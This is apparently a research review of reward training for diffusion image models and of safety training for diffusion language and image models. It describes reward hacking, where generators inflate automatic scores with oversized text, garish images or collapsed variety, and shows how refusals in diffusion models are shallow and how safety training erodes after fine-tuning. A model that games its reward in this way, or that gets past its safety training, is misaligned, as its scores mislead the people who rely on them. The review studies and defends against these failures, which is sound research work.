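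According to the same survey, training on aesthetic or preference scores tends to produce oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, and training on agreement with the prompt can deform objects. Scorers may also treat leftover noise as fine texture. Rule-based rewards are even narrower. A text reader checks only the letters and an object detector checks only the objects, so neither penalises an ugly image.

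### Why a second scorer may not help

Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The better of two random images would have the higher score 75% of the time, which is within the range in the table. Among images that score 2 points above average, 1 of those points comes from quality and the other from error, on average.

Scoring the same images again with the same scorer would give the full 2-point gain. A second scorer with unrelated errors would give the true gain of 1 point. If the second scorer's errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, it would give 1.8 points, and 0.8 points of error would be mistaken for improvement.

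Training a model on a preference score can do more damage than using the score to select among its images, because training can lead the model to produce images unlike any the scorer learned from, and the scorer's errors on those images may be much larger. Testing on new prompts offers little protection, since the scorer has the same biases on those prompts.

Three of the usual scorers, PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, build on CLIP, so they may all miss details that CLIP misses. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that Wallace and colleagues used for Diffusion-DPO. A higher PickScore after Diffusion-DPO therefore partly reflects that the scorer and the generator were trained on the same people's preferences, even though Diffusion-DPO uses no reward model.

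### Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking" in Flow-GRPO. To check for it, they used models trained with and without the KL penalty to generate images for DrawBench's varied prompts, then scored the images with measures other than the task reward. The PickScore column here uses DrawBench prompts, so its values differ from the task scores.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
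|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Writing text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Writing text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
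| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval models have the same task score, but the one trained without the penalty makes much worse images by every other measure. With the penalty, quality stays close to its starting level, and three of the five scores rise. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalised model reaches the same reward with longer training, so the penalty is not just a way of stopping early.

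The PickScore models are harder to judge from the table because each measure scores one image at a time and so misses a lack of variety. Without the penalty, all five measures improved, and the aesthetic score was the highest of any run. But the images all had the same style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. A model that produced the same excellent photograph for every dog prompt would still get an excellent average. Liu and colleagues suspect that the other scores also stayed high because these measures overlap with PickScore.

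The claim that little hacking occurs therefore applies to the runs with a well-chosen penalty, and the evidence for it is mainly automatic scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hacking still occurs for some prompts.

### What people noticed

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, asked 21 people to compare images that four models generated from prompts calling for written text. All four were versions of FLUX.1-dev, a large flow matching model: the untuned model, two checkpoints from a Flow-GRPO run, and a model trained with GDRO, their own method. For each of 20 sets of images, the participants chose the best one for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could declare a tie between the trained models.

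| | Automatic text accuracy | Votes for text | Votes for match to prompt | Votes for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, later checkpoint | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Tie between trained models | – | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

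Training clearly improved the spelling, since people almost never chose the untuned model's text as the best. But they saw little difference in text between the trained models, and the one that scored 0.95 got less than half as many votes for quality as the one that scored 0.87. The two Flow-GRPO checkpoints may have split votes because their images were alike, but even combined they won only 26% of the quality votes, fewer than the untuned model alone.

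Flow-GRPO raised the score by making the letters larger and straighter, which made them easier for the automatic reader to recognize. The letters eventually crowded out everything else, and in one picture a map turned into a giant banner. In another example, GDRO wrote the right words at a slant and scored 0.50, while Flow-GRPO's larger, level text scored 1.0.

Wang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they chose the settings and checkpoints. They don't report whether their Flow-GRPO run used a KL penalty, which made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' results. In Wang and colleagues' run, the averaged UnifiedReward score fell by 0.13 between the untuned model and the later checkpoint. In Liu and colleagues' text experiment, it fell by 0.18 without the penalty and rose by 0.09 with it, so Wang and colleagues' run may have had a weak penalty or none.

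However, a KL penalty might not have been enough. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, also compared their method with Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, but they used one. At a text accuracy of 0.94, Flow-GRPO's PickScore had fallen from 21.97 to 21.37, about as much as in Liu and colleagues' run without a penalty. The right penalty strength probably depends on the model and the task.

#### Would an automatic judge have noticed?

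UnifiedReward's scores reflected some of the damage that people saw. Its style score fell from 3.26 for the untuned model to 3.05 for the later checkpoint, though its coherence score fell only slightly, from 3.76 to 3.71. But it rated the earlier checkpoint slightly above the untuned model for how well its images matched the prompt, while people gave that checkpoint far fewer votes.

On GenEval, UnifiedReward's score for how well images match the prompt kept rising while Flow-GRPO's images turned into flat drawings with almost no detail. GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so an image can lose everything else and still match the prompt perfectly.

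Wang and colleagues propose a corrected score that combines the task reward r with the average UnifiedReward score û:

corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

This formula gives the later checkpoint a score of 0.48, still above the untuned model's 0.45, although people gave the untuned model four times as many votes for quality. Better spelling has some value, so the score isn't necessarily wrong. But the formula's balance between spelling and quality is arbitrary rather than based on people's choices.

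#### Why GDRO did better

GDRO trains on a fixed set of images, 16 per prompt, generated and scored before training. Like Diffusion-DPO, it gives each image an implicit reward, which is the difference between the reference model's prediction error and the trained model's (reference minus trained), multiplied by β. It uses a softmax to turn the real rewards into one set of shares and the implicit rewards into another, and trains the model to make the two sets match. For example, if three images have rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, their target shares at GDRO's temperature of 0.05 are 71%, 26% and 4%. GDRO then removes the best image and repeats the comparison, with targets of 88% and 12% for the other two. With only two images and a temperature near zero, the loss becomes Diffusion-DPO's.

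GDRO also shares a weakness with Diffusion-DPO. Training can make the best image in a group less likely while reducing the likelihood of the others faster. Wang and colleagues therefore add the ordinary denoising loss on the best image in each group. Image quality collapsed without it.

A fixed dataset probably helps limit hacking. In online training, a model that makes its letters slightly larger gets a higher score, then generates still larger letters for the next round. GDRO's training images never change, so this cycle can't start. But the method also can't explore solutions that the original model doesn't produce, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

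GDRO reached a text accuracy of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU-hours, compared with 59.7 for Flow-GRPO. With β halved to 6, GDRO reached 0.85 after only 100 steps, but the images had stripes across them.

### How much variety disappears?

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much diversity Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost. They generated several images for each prompt, extracted features with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and averaged the cosine distance between every pair. The table also includes results for their method, GARDO.

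| Training | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, Flow-GRPO's diversity fell by 17% on the text task and 29% on GenEval. DiffusionNFT, which uses no step probabilities, lost 46% when He and colleagues trained it on GenEval without a penalty, so the loss of diversity is not limited to Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler.

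This happens because the objective adds up the rewards of individual images and doesn't reward variety, so without a penalty the best policy produces only the highest-scoring kind of image. With the KL penalty, the best policy instead multiplies each image's original probability by exp(reward/β), so even a slight bias in the scorer can still remove a whole style. If photographs score just 0.2 higher than paintings and β is 0.04, photographs become about 150 times as common relative to paintings as they were before.

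With the penalty, runs scored 7 points lower on text and 14 points lower on GenEval after the same number of steps. These runs also left out the division by the group's standard deviation, but that change alone lowered scores by at most a point. The remedies that follow try to prevent hacking while losing less of the task reward.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose rewards look unreliable. To judge reliability, it takes the share of the batch that an image beats under the training reward and subtracts the average share it beats under two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

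Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch for text accuracy, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The difference between the first figure and the average of the other two is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so its high reward is suspicious. An image that beats 60% of the batch on all three has a difference of zero. GARDO starts by penalising the 10% of images with the largest differences and adjusts this percentage during training. The check depends on the scorers having different weaknesses. If all three give high scores to oversaturated colours, the check will miss a garish image.

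GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after at most 100 updates. This keeps the penalty from holding back a model that has already improved, but leaves no fixed reference to limit how far the model can drift over the whole run.

To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. An image at a distance of 0.30 gets six times the weight of a near-duplicate at 0.05. Negative advantages stay the same, so an image isn't rewarded merely for being strange.

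GARDO kept almost all of the task reward that unpenalised training achieved, and its images on GenEval were more diverse than the original model's. Removing the diversity weighting lowered the GenEval diversity score from 24.95 to 19.98. The method also makes new skills easier to learn. Models trained on counts from one to nine produced exactly ten objects 38% of the time with GARDO, 28% with unpenalised GRPO and 9% with GRPO and a strong KL penalty, compared with 1% for the untrained model.

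GARDO doesn't remove every sign of reward hacking. On GenEval, its HPSv3 score was 9.27, below the original model's 9.70. When He and colleagues added GARDO to DiffusionNFT, HPSv3 rose to 12.17, but diversity was still a third lower than in the untrained model.

These results come only from automatic measures. He et al. describe the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward as unseen tests, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. PickScore and HPSv3 are more independent, and GARDO still scores higher than unpenalised GRPO on both.

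Li and colleagues tested GARDO as a rival to their own method, and their results partly support GARDO. On FLUX.1-dev, its images were about 10% more diverse than Flow-GRPO's after text training and 18% more diverse after GenEval training. After training on PickScore, where a scorer's bias toward certain styles is most likely to reduce diversity, the difference was only about 1%.

### Anchoring the model to real images

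Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) changes the direction of the KL penalty. In the notation of Liu, He and Li, it minimises

L_RL + α · KL(p_data ‖ π_θ)

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and p_data is the distribution of a set of real or previously collected images. The usual penalty, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over images that the current model produces. If the model stops producing one kind of image, that kind no longer appears in the average.

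Take a prompt for which half the images should be photographs and half paintings. The table gives the two penalties as paintings disappear:

| Share of paintings | Usual KL penalty | KL penalty from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In this example, the usual penalty cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so a large enough reward outweighs it, whereas the penalty from the data grows without limit. Minimising the penalty from the data is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data, and the ordinary denoising loss is a natural substitute for that objective.

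If the anchor's data lacks paintings or contains many poor images, the penalty will preserve those faults. The penalty also doesn't correct the reward, which can still push the model towards bad images as long as the model keeps producing the other kinds often enough.

DDRL has the largest human test among these remedies. Liu, He and Li report 10,000 human evaluations and more than a million GPU-hours of experiments. Their account doesn't include the vote shares, so we can't estimate from it how much better people found DDRL's images.

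### Making the reward harder to exploit

Other methods leave the penalty alone and change how training uses the reward.

#### Pairwise comparisons

GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so four images that score 0.802, 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Differences in score this small may be only noise in the reward model.

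Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise preference model compares every image with every other in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. He et al. object that this takes much more computation. A group of 24 images, for example, needs 276 comparisons. The method also works only with rewards that express a preference.

Win rates alone don't solve the problem. If the pairwise model ranked the four images in the same order, their win rates would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and normalising these as usual would give exactly the same advantages as before. Pref-GRPO can therefore help only if the pairwise model ranks close pairs more reliably than comparing their separate scores does, or if its inconsistent answers bring the win rates closer together.

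He and colleagues tried the simpler change of not dividing by the standard deviation. When they trained for text without a KL penalty, this raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37 and HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, while accuracy fell by only one point. Diversity and HPSv3 were still well below the untrained model's, so amplified noise explains only a small part of the damage. That comparison again used automatic scorers. Neither He and colleagues nor Kim and Sim (2026), who also discuss Pref-GRPO in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, mention a human test of that method.

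#### Flattening the reward landscape

Kim and Sim work with methods that send the reward's gradient through the sampler, such as ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp. These methods can find tiny changes to an image that raise its score without visibly improving it, like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. Kim and Sim suspect that these false gains lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the image causes a large change in the score.

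They therefore replace an image's reward with the lowest reward nearby:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ of size less than ρ

Suppose one image scores 0.90, but a slight change could lower its score to 0.40. Another scores 0.70 and stays above 0.65 under any change of the same size. Ordinary training favours the first image and flattened training the second. Searching all possible changes would take too long, so Kim and Sim take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

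r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖)

They also move the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update. Neither change requires retraining the reward model.

Some evidence links sharpness to hacking. When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). But these two scores also come from reward models, which Kim and Sim used as stand-ins for human preference because they couldn't measure it for every image. The measurements also follow a model through training, so sharpness could rise while the scores fall without one causing the other.

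The largest improvement came with AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |

Plain AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 but lowered PickScore, as one would expect from reward hacking. Flattening raised both scores, but its largest effect was on the training reward. Plain AlignProp had hardly improved that reward, so much of flattening's benefit may come from more successful optimisation rather than less hacking.

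The effect was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger model. ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and flattening brought it back to 22.41. Flattening also kept ReFL's images closer to the original model's, with an FID of 48.7 instead of 76.4, but it moved DRTune's images slightly further away. DRTune is another gradient method.

Besides the automatic scorers, 17 people compared the images. Kim and Sim treat the human comparison as supporting evidence and acknowledge that it is too small for definite conclusions.

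### Matching a distribution instead of maximising a score

Li and colleagues argue that maximising an average reward naturally concentrates the model on a few high-scoring images. Their method, TMPO (trajectory matching policy optimisation), instead trains the model to produce images in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β here controls how strongly the distribution favours high-reward images.

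For each prompt, the method generates K denoising trajectories and computes two sets of shares. One set, q_i, is what the rewards call for:

q_i = exp(βR_i) / (the sum of the same expression over the group)

The other, p_i, is the current model's probability for trajectory i divided by the total for the group. Dividing within the group removes the normalising constant, just as taking a difference did in DPO. The advantage is

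A_i = log q_i − log p_i

Suppose three trajectories have rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the model currently gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of the group's probability. With β = 5, their target shares are 47%, 47% and 6%.

| Reward | Current share | Target share | GRPO advantage | TMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 47% | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 47% | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6% | −1.41 | −0.46 |

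GRPO reinforces both good trajectories equally, although one is already much more common. TMPO lowers the probability of the common one and raises that of the rare one. Once their shares of probability match the targets, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't concentrate probability any further.

Li and colleagues prove that the average of these advantages, weighted by q_i, is KL(q ‖ p), which grows without limit as the probability p assigns to a good trajectory approaches zero. DDRL's penalty has the same property. But the proof covers only the trajectories in the group. If the model never generates paintings, none enter the group, and the model isn't penalized for their absence. So the method can protect the variety the model still has, but can't reliably restore a kind of image the model no longer generates.

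TMPO limits computation by arranging its trajectories as a tree. It adds noise at three points and splits each branch into three at each point, which gives 27 images that share many of their steps. On FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward, an iteration took 68 seconds, compared with 109 for Flow-GRPO.

| FLUX.1-dev after PickScore training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
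| Untrained | 22.60 | 0.310 | 1.12 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 0.377 | 1.60 | 0.209 |
| GARDO | 23.96 | 0.343 | 1.57 | 0.212 |
| TMPO | 24.28 | 0.373 | 1.61 | 0.252 |

The diversity column again averages cosine distances between images, but uses DINOv2 features. TMPO matched Flow-GRPO's preference scores while making the images about 20% more varied. Flow-GRPO lost only 2% of the original diversity here, so its KL penalty prevented most of the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw without one. TMPO also did better on another diversity measure, based on distances in the latent space of an image autoencoder.

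TMPO's main comparisons use only automatic scorers, and the diversity measure can't distinguish useful variety from unwanted variety. If the prompt asks for a red car on a beach, different cars, beaches and viewpoints increase the distance between images, but so do missing cars and distorted wheels. TMPO's good preference scores make widespread errors unlikely, but people would still have to look at groups of images together to judge whether they value the added variety.

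## Does safety training hold in models that generate by denoising?

Preference training can also teach a model what not to produce. A language model learns to refuse to help with a crime, and an image model learns to leave out the violence a prompt asks for. Safety researchers measure the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that get harmful output, and check that the model still handles ordinary prompts. For denoising models, they also need to know whether a refusal holds throughout the output and whether the model still refuses after later training.

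### Where does a refusal take hold?

An autoregressive model that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" conditions every later token on those words. Its safety training can therefore work mainly through the first few tokens, which researchers call shallow alignment. A masked diffusion model may fill in the middle of an answer before the beginning, so its design doesn't guarantee that a refusal learned for the opening will affect the middle.

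Measurements partly support this argument from the architecture. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) filled in harmful answers to 150 prompts step by step. At each step they compared LLaDA Instruct's predictions with those of the base model, which has had no safety training. The KL divergence between the two was large in the first few steps and then fell quickly, whether the tokens were filled in from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. LLaDA 1.5 showed the same pattern.

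In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of when a refusal appears from the effect of where it appears in the text. They put a refusal sentence into a 128-token answer before denoising began and varied its position. In LLaDA's base model, the harmful-response rate fell from 86% to 8% with the sentence at the start, 35% with it a quarter of the way in, and 42% with it three-quarters of the way in. A refusal placed early in denoising therefore helps anywhere in the text, but most at the beginning. Text fixed early can also push a safety-trained model towards complying.

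Diffusion language models can in theory generate tokens in any order, but *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found that LLaDA, Dream and a third diffusion model fill in their answers roughly from left to right, for harmless and harmful prompts alike. Their safety weaknesses may therefore come partly from the same shallow alignment found in autoregressive models.

### Teaching every position to stop

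A2D, short for any-order, any-step defence, changes the targets of the ordinary masked training loss. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and training masks 40 of them. The network learns to restore the original 40 tokens if the answer is safe, and to predict the end-of-text marker at all 40 positions if it is harmful. The masked share varies from almost nothing to everything, so the network learns to stop at any stage of a harmful answer and at any position.

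The end marker seems to be a good refusal signal because models already use it routinely. Other tokens gave nearly as much protection, but with them the model scored between 55.3 and 60.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2 with the end marker.

Jeung and colleagues trained three models on 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They evaluated each model on plain harmful requests and four kinds of adversarial test. The table compares A2D with ordinary refusal training and VRPO, the preference method behind LLaDA 1.5, applied here to safety preferences.

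| Model and added training | Harmful: plain requests | Harmful: average of five tests | General ability | Maths and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 14.6 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 |
| + refusal training | 5.0 | 51.5 | 66.2 | 37.0 | 29.8 |
| + VRPO | 2.5 | 21.6 | 66.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| + A2D | 2.1 | 6.8 | 66.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.7 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 32.0 |
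| + refusal training | 7.1 | 49.6 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 29.3 |
| + VRPO | 11.0 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 32.1 |
| + A2D | 5.0 | 9.1 | 66.9 | 44.8 | 35.6 |
| Dream | 0.2 | 40.2 | 63.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| + refusal training | 0.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| + VRPO | 0.0 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 56.4 |
| + A2D | 0.0 | 2.8 | 62.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 |

Testing only plain requests would be misleading. Dream almost never answers them harmfully, but its average rate of harmful answers across all five tests is 40%. LLaDA 1.5 is barely safer than LLaDA Instruct, even though some of the preference pairs it was trained on concerned safety.

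VRPO with safety data helped LLaDA Instruct a great deal but LLaDA 1.5 much less, and the experiment doesn't show why. VRPO and A2D used different versions of the BeaverTails data, so the difference in data may explain part of A2D's lead.

The protection also held when the sampler changed. On one adversarial test, LLaDA's harmful-response rate across five filling orders fell from 71–77% to 9–23% after A2D. Left-to-right filling was the worst of the five.

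A2D lowers scores on the ability benchmarks only slightly, and the trained models refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On 70 longer prompts of this kind, A2D reduced the share that LLaDA answered from 56% to 47% but raised the share that LLaDA 1.5 answered from 46% to 54%.

### Aligning the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues focus on tokens 20 to 60. For each training step, their method, middle-token safety alignment (MOSA), draws one refusal sentence and one harmful sentence. It slides each sentence through this window, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens at every possible position and keeps the highest total. The reward is the refusal's highest total minus the harmful sentence's, so totals of −9 and −6 give a reward of −3. Training is meant to increase this reward, and the objective also includes the usual KL penalty.

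Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from the model's own probabilities rather than a judgement of a finished answer, so in this respect it is closer to DPO. The refusal sentences include an end marker, so an answer that starts badly should at least end soon.

Training LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two GPUs. A control run used the same data and reward but targeted the opening tokens instead of the middle ones, which MOSA targets. Averaged over eight adversarial tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the harmful-response rate was 73% for the original model, 30% for the control and 7% for MOSA. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the training itself, and the rest came from targeting the middle tokens. Results on Dream were similar.

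| | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 69.8 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Trained on opening tokens | 67.4 | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| MOSA | 68.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |

These tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether MOSA refuses too much. An automatic judge scored the answers for practical harm. It agreed with the median of five human raters on 92 of 100 sampled answers, but missed 14% of the harmful ones. With MOSA, some answers begin to comply before the refusal appears and then turn incoherent. The judge can count such an answer as a successful defence, even though the model didn't refuse from the start.

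Xie and colleagues conclude that the middle of an answer matters more for safety than the beginning, while Wang and colleagues found the opposite. In their position tests, Xie and colleagues changed both the wording and the position of the inserted text, so they can't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same, so their measurement is cleaner. MOSA still outperformed its control. Training the middle may add more safety, even if the beginning has more influence, because earlier safety training neglected the middle.

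### Using a refusal that is already forming

Wang and colleagues also found that a refusal word was the model's top prediction somewhere near the start of 98% of LLaDA's harmful answers, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4% of them. Among safe answers, the figures were 100% and 98%. Dream's results were similar, but its list of refusal words includes "really" and "information", so some of the words counted may not have signalled refusal.

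One remedy, refusal-aware early commitment, needs no training. Early in generation, if refusal words near the start of the answer keep enough probability for three steps in a row, the sampler fixes one in place. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, this lowered the harmful-response rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. GSM8K accuracy fell by only 0.2 points for both models. LLaDA still answers nearly a quarter of the HarmBench requests harmfully, so the method can supplement safety training but not replace it.

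*TAP* (Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) reserves a position in the sequence where the model chooses, at each step, whether to answer, wait, ask for clarification or mark the request as unsafe. After training on 12,465 examples, only 256 of them unsafe, LLaDA's base model flagged every unsafe prompt in the test.

A classifier that read a different position in the network did just as well, so the result doesn't show that a dedicated slot recognises danger better. However, when the model feeds the slot's decision back into denoising, changing that decision can change the text. Preeti and colleagues found that this effect was stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model but varied between the four decisions. They also drew training prompts from three of the benchmarks in their safety tests. They report that good refusals depended on a varied set of unsafe prompts.

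### Is diffusion the cause?

The main experiments behind A2D, MOSA and refusal-aware commitment compare diffusion models only with one another, not with an autoregressive model of similar size given the same training and tests. They show that current diffusion models have shallow safety training and that broader training helps, but they can't show that autoregressive models would do better. Xie and colleagues argue that aligning the middle of a response makes little sense for an autoregressive model, because the opening determines what follows. They didn't test this, and an autoregressive model could also learn from examples that turn to a refusal halfway through.

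Rates from separate papers can't replace that comparison. On the same adversarial version of StrongREJECT, Jeung and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 82.1% for LLaDA, while Wang and colleagues measured 8.6%. Answer length could explain part of the difference. Jeung and colleagues chose 512-token answers because these gave high rates.

DiffusionGemma and its autoregressive parent, Gemma 4, would be a good pair for such a test. DiffusionGemma's model card, Google's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) makes almost the same claims in almost the same words. Neither document shows whether converting the model to diffusion changed how safe it is.

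### Training image models on safe and unsafe pairs

Because image models can't learn to refuse in words, *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; first called SafetyDPO) teaches them to draw a safe version of the scene. A language model writes unsafe prompts for 723 concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. It then rewrites each prompt without the harmful part, and the image model draws both versions. This produces 15,690 training pairs without human labelling.

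Each pair goes through the Diffusion-DPO loss twice, with the safe image as the preferred one both times. The first pass uses the unsafe prompt, which teaches the model to ignore the harmful part. The second uses the safe prompt, so that the model can still follow ordinary requests. Without the second pass, images matched their prompts less closely and more of them were unsafe.

The team trained a separate LoRA add-on for each of the seven categories, then merged them. For each neuron, they kept the version that most often had the strongest response to unsafe prompts. The merged add-on left 4–9% of images unsafe in each category, compared with 16–22% for a single add-on trained on all seven.

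| | Unsafe images: AlignGuard's test prompts | Unsafe images: I2P, written by people | FID (lower is better) | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SD 1.5 + AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| SD 2.1 | 51% | 35% | 70.5 | 35.0 |
| SD 2.1 + AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 72.0 | 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% | 31% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| SDXL + AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

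The last two columns show results on ordinary captions. These worsened only slightly for the two older models, but SDXL's FID rose by 6.3. Variety hardly changed in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell slightly in SDXL.

The choice of preferred image mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues used a black image instead, the closest thing to a refusal, 21% of the test images were still unsafe and FID rose to 85.4. Two similar scenes differ mainly in the harmful part, so training on the contrast between them probably targets the harm more precisely.

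A low unsafe rate means little without a check on image quality, much as a high reward can hide reward hacking. Applying an older concept-erasing method to all 723 concepts cut the unsafe rate to 2%, but the resulting model had an FID of 245, so it had practically lost the ability to generate realistic images.

The safety figures come from two automatic classifiers, which also flag 6% of images made from ordinary captions. AlignGuard's 7% on its own test prompts is therefore close to the lowest rate we could expect from them. The classifiers detect only visibly disturbing content and nudity, so they don't cover every harm. *FVH-Bench* (2026) also includes financial fraud and forged credentials, which the classifiers could miss because a forged certificate can look harmless.

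### Does the effect survive further training?

For diffusion language models, the evidence comes from one baseline in the A2D experiments. Fine-tuning on only the safe part of BeaverTails raised the harmful-response rate on plain requests from 14.6% to 44.0% for LLaDA and from 0.2% to 31.5% for Dream. Training data without harmful answers can weaken refusals, perhaps because the model practises answering rather than refusing. This result concerns the models' original safety training. Jeung and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model after applying A2D, and Wang and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

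There is more evidence for images, but it is older and concerns methods that erase concepts without using preference pairs. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used two such methods, ESD and SDD, to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the models on three sets of cartoon-style pictures, which they had checked for nudity. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found exposed body parts. The last column is the average over the three sets.

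| Safety training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, all parameters | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| ESD, add-on left in place | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| ESD, add-on detached during fine-tuning | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD, all parameters | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| SDD, add-on left in place | 3.7 | 29.1 |
| SDD, add-on detached during fine-tuning | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Nudity came back early in fine-tuning, before the models had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suspect that the parameters first move back towards their state before the safety training. Their remedy is to keep that training in a separate add-on, fine-tune the original model without it and attach it again afterwards:

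final weights = original weights + safety add-on + fine-tuning add-on

Fine-tuning cannot undo the add-on's training if the add-on is detached first. Detaching it protected less well against a broader set of harmful content. Fine-tuning still raised the share of inappropriate images after ESD from 41% to 49%, compared with 67% when the add-on was left in place.

AlignGuard doesn't test later fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether preference-based safety training is any sturdier. That training is also a small change to a model that once produced the unwanted images, so there is reason to expect the same problem.

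The two teams' advice also conflicts. Liu and colleagues recommend merging the safety add-on into a model's weights before release so that users can't simply remove it, while Kim and colleagues' remedy requires keeping it separate. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can keep the add-on separate without letting customers remove it, but a developer who publishes the weights has to choose which advice to follow.
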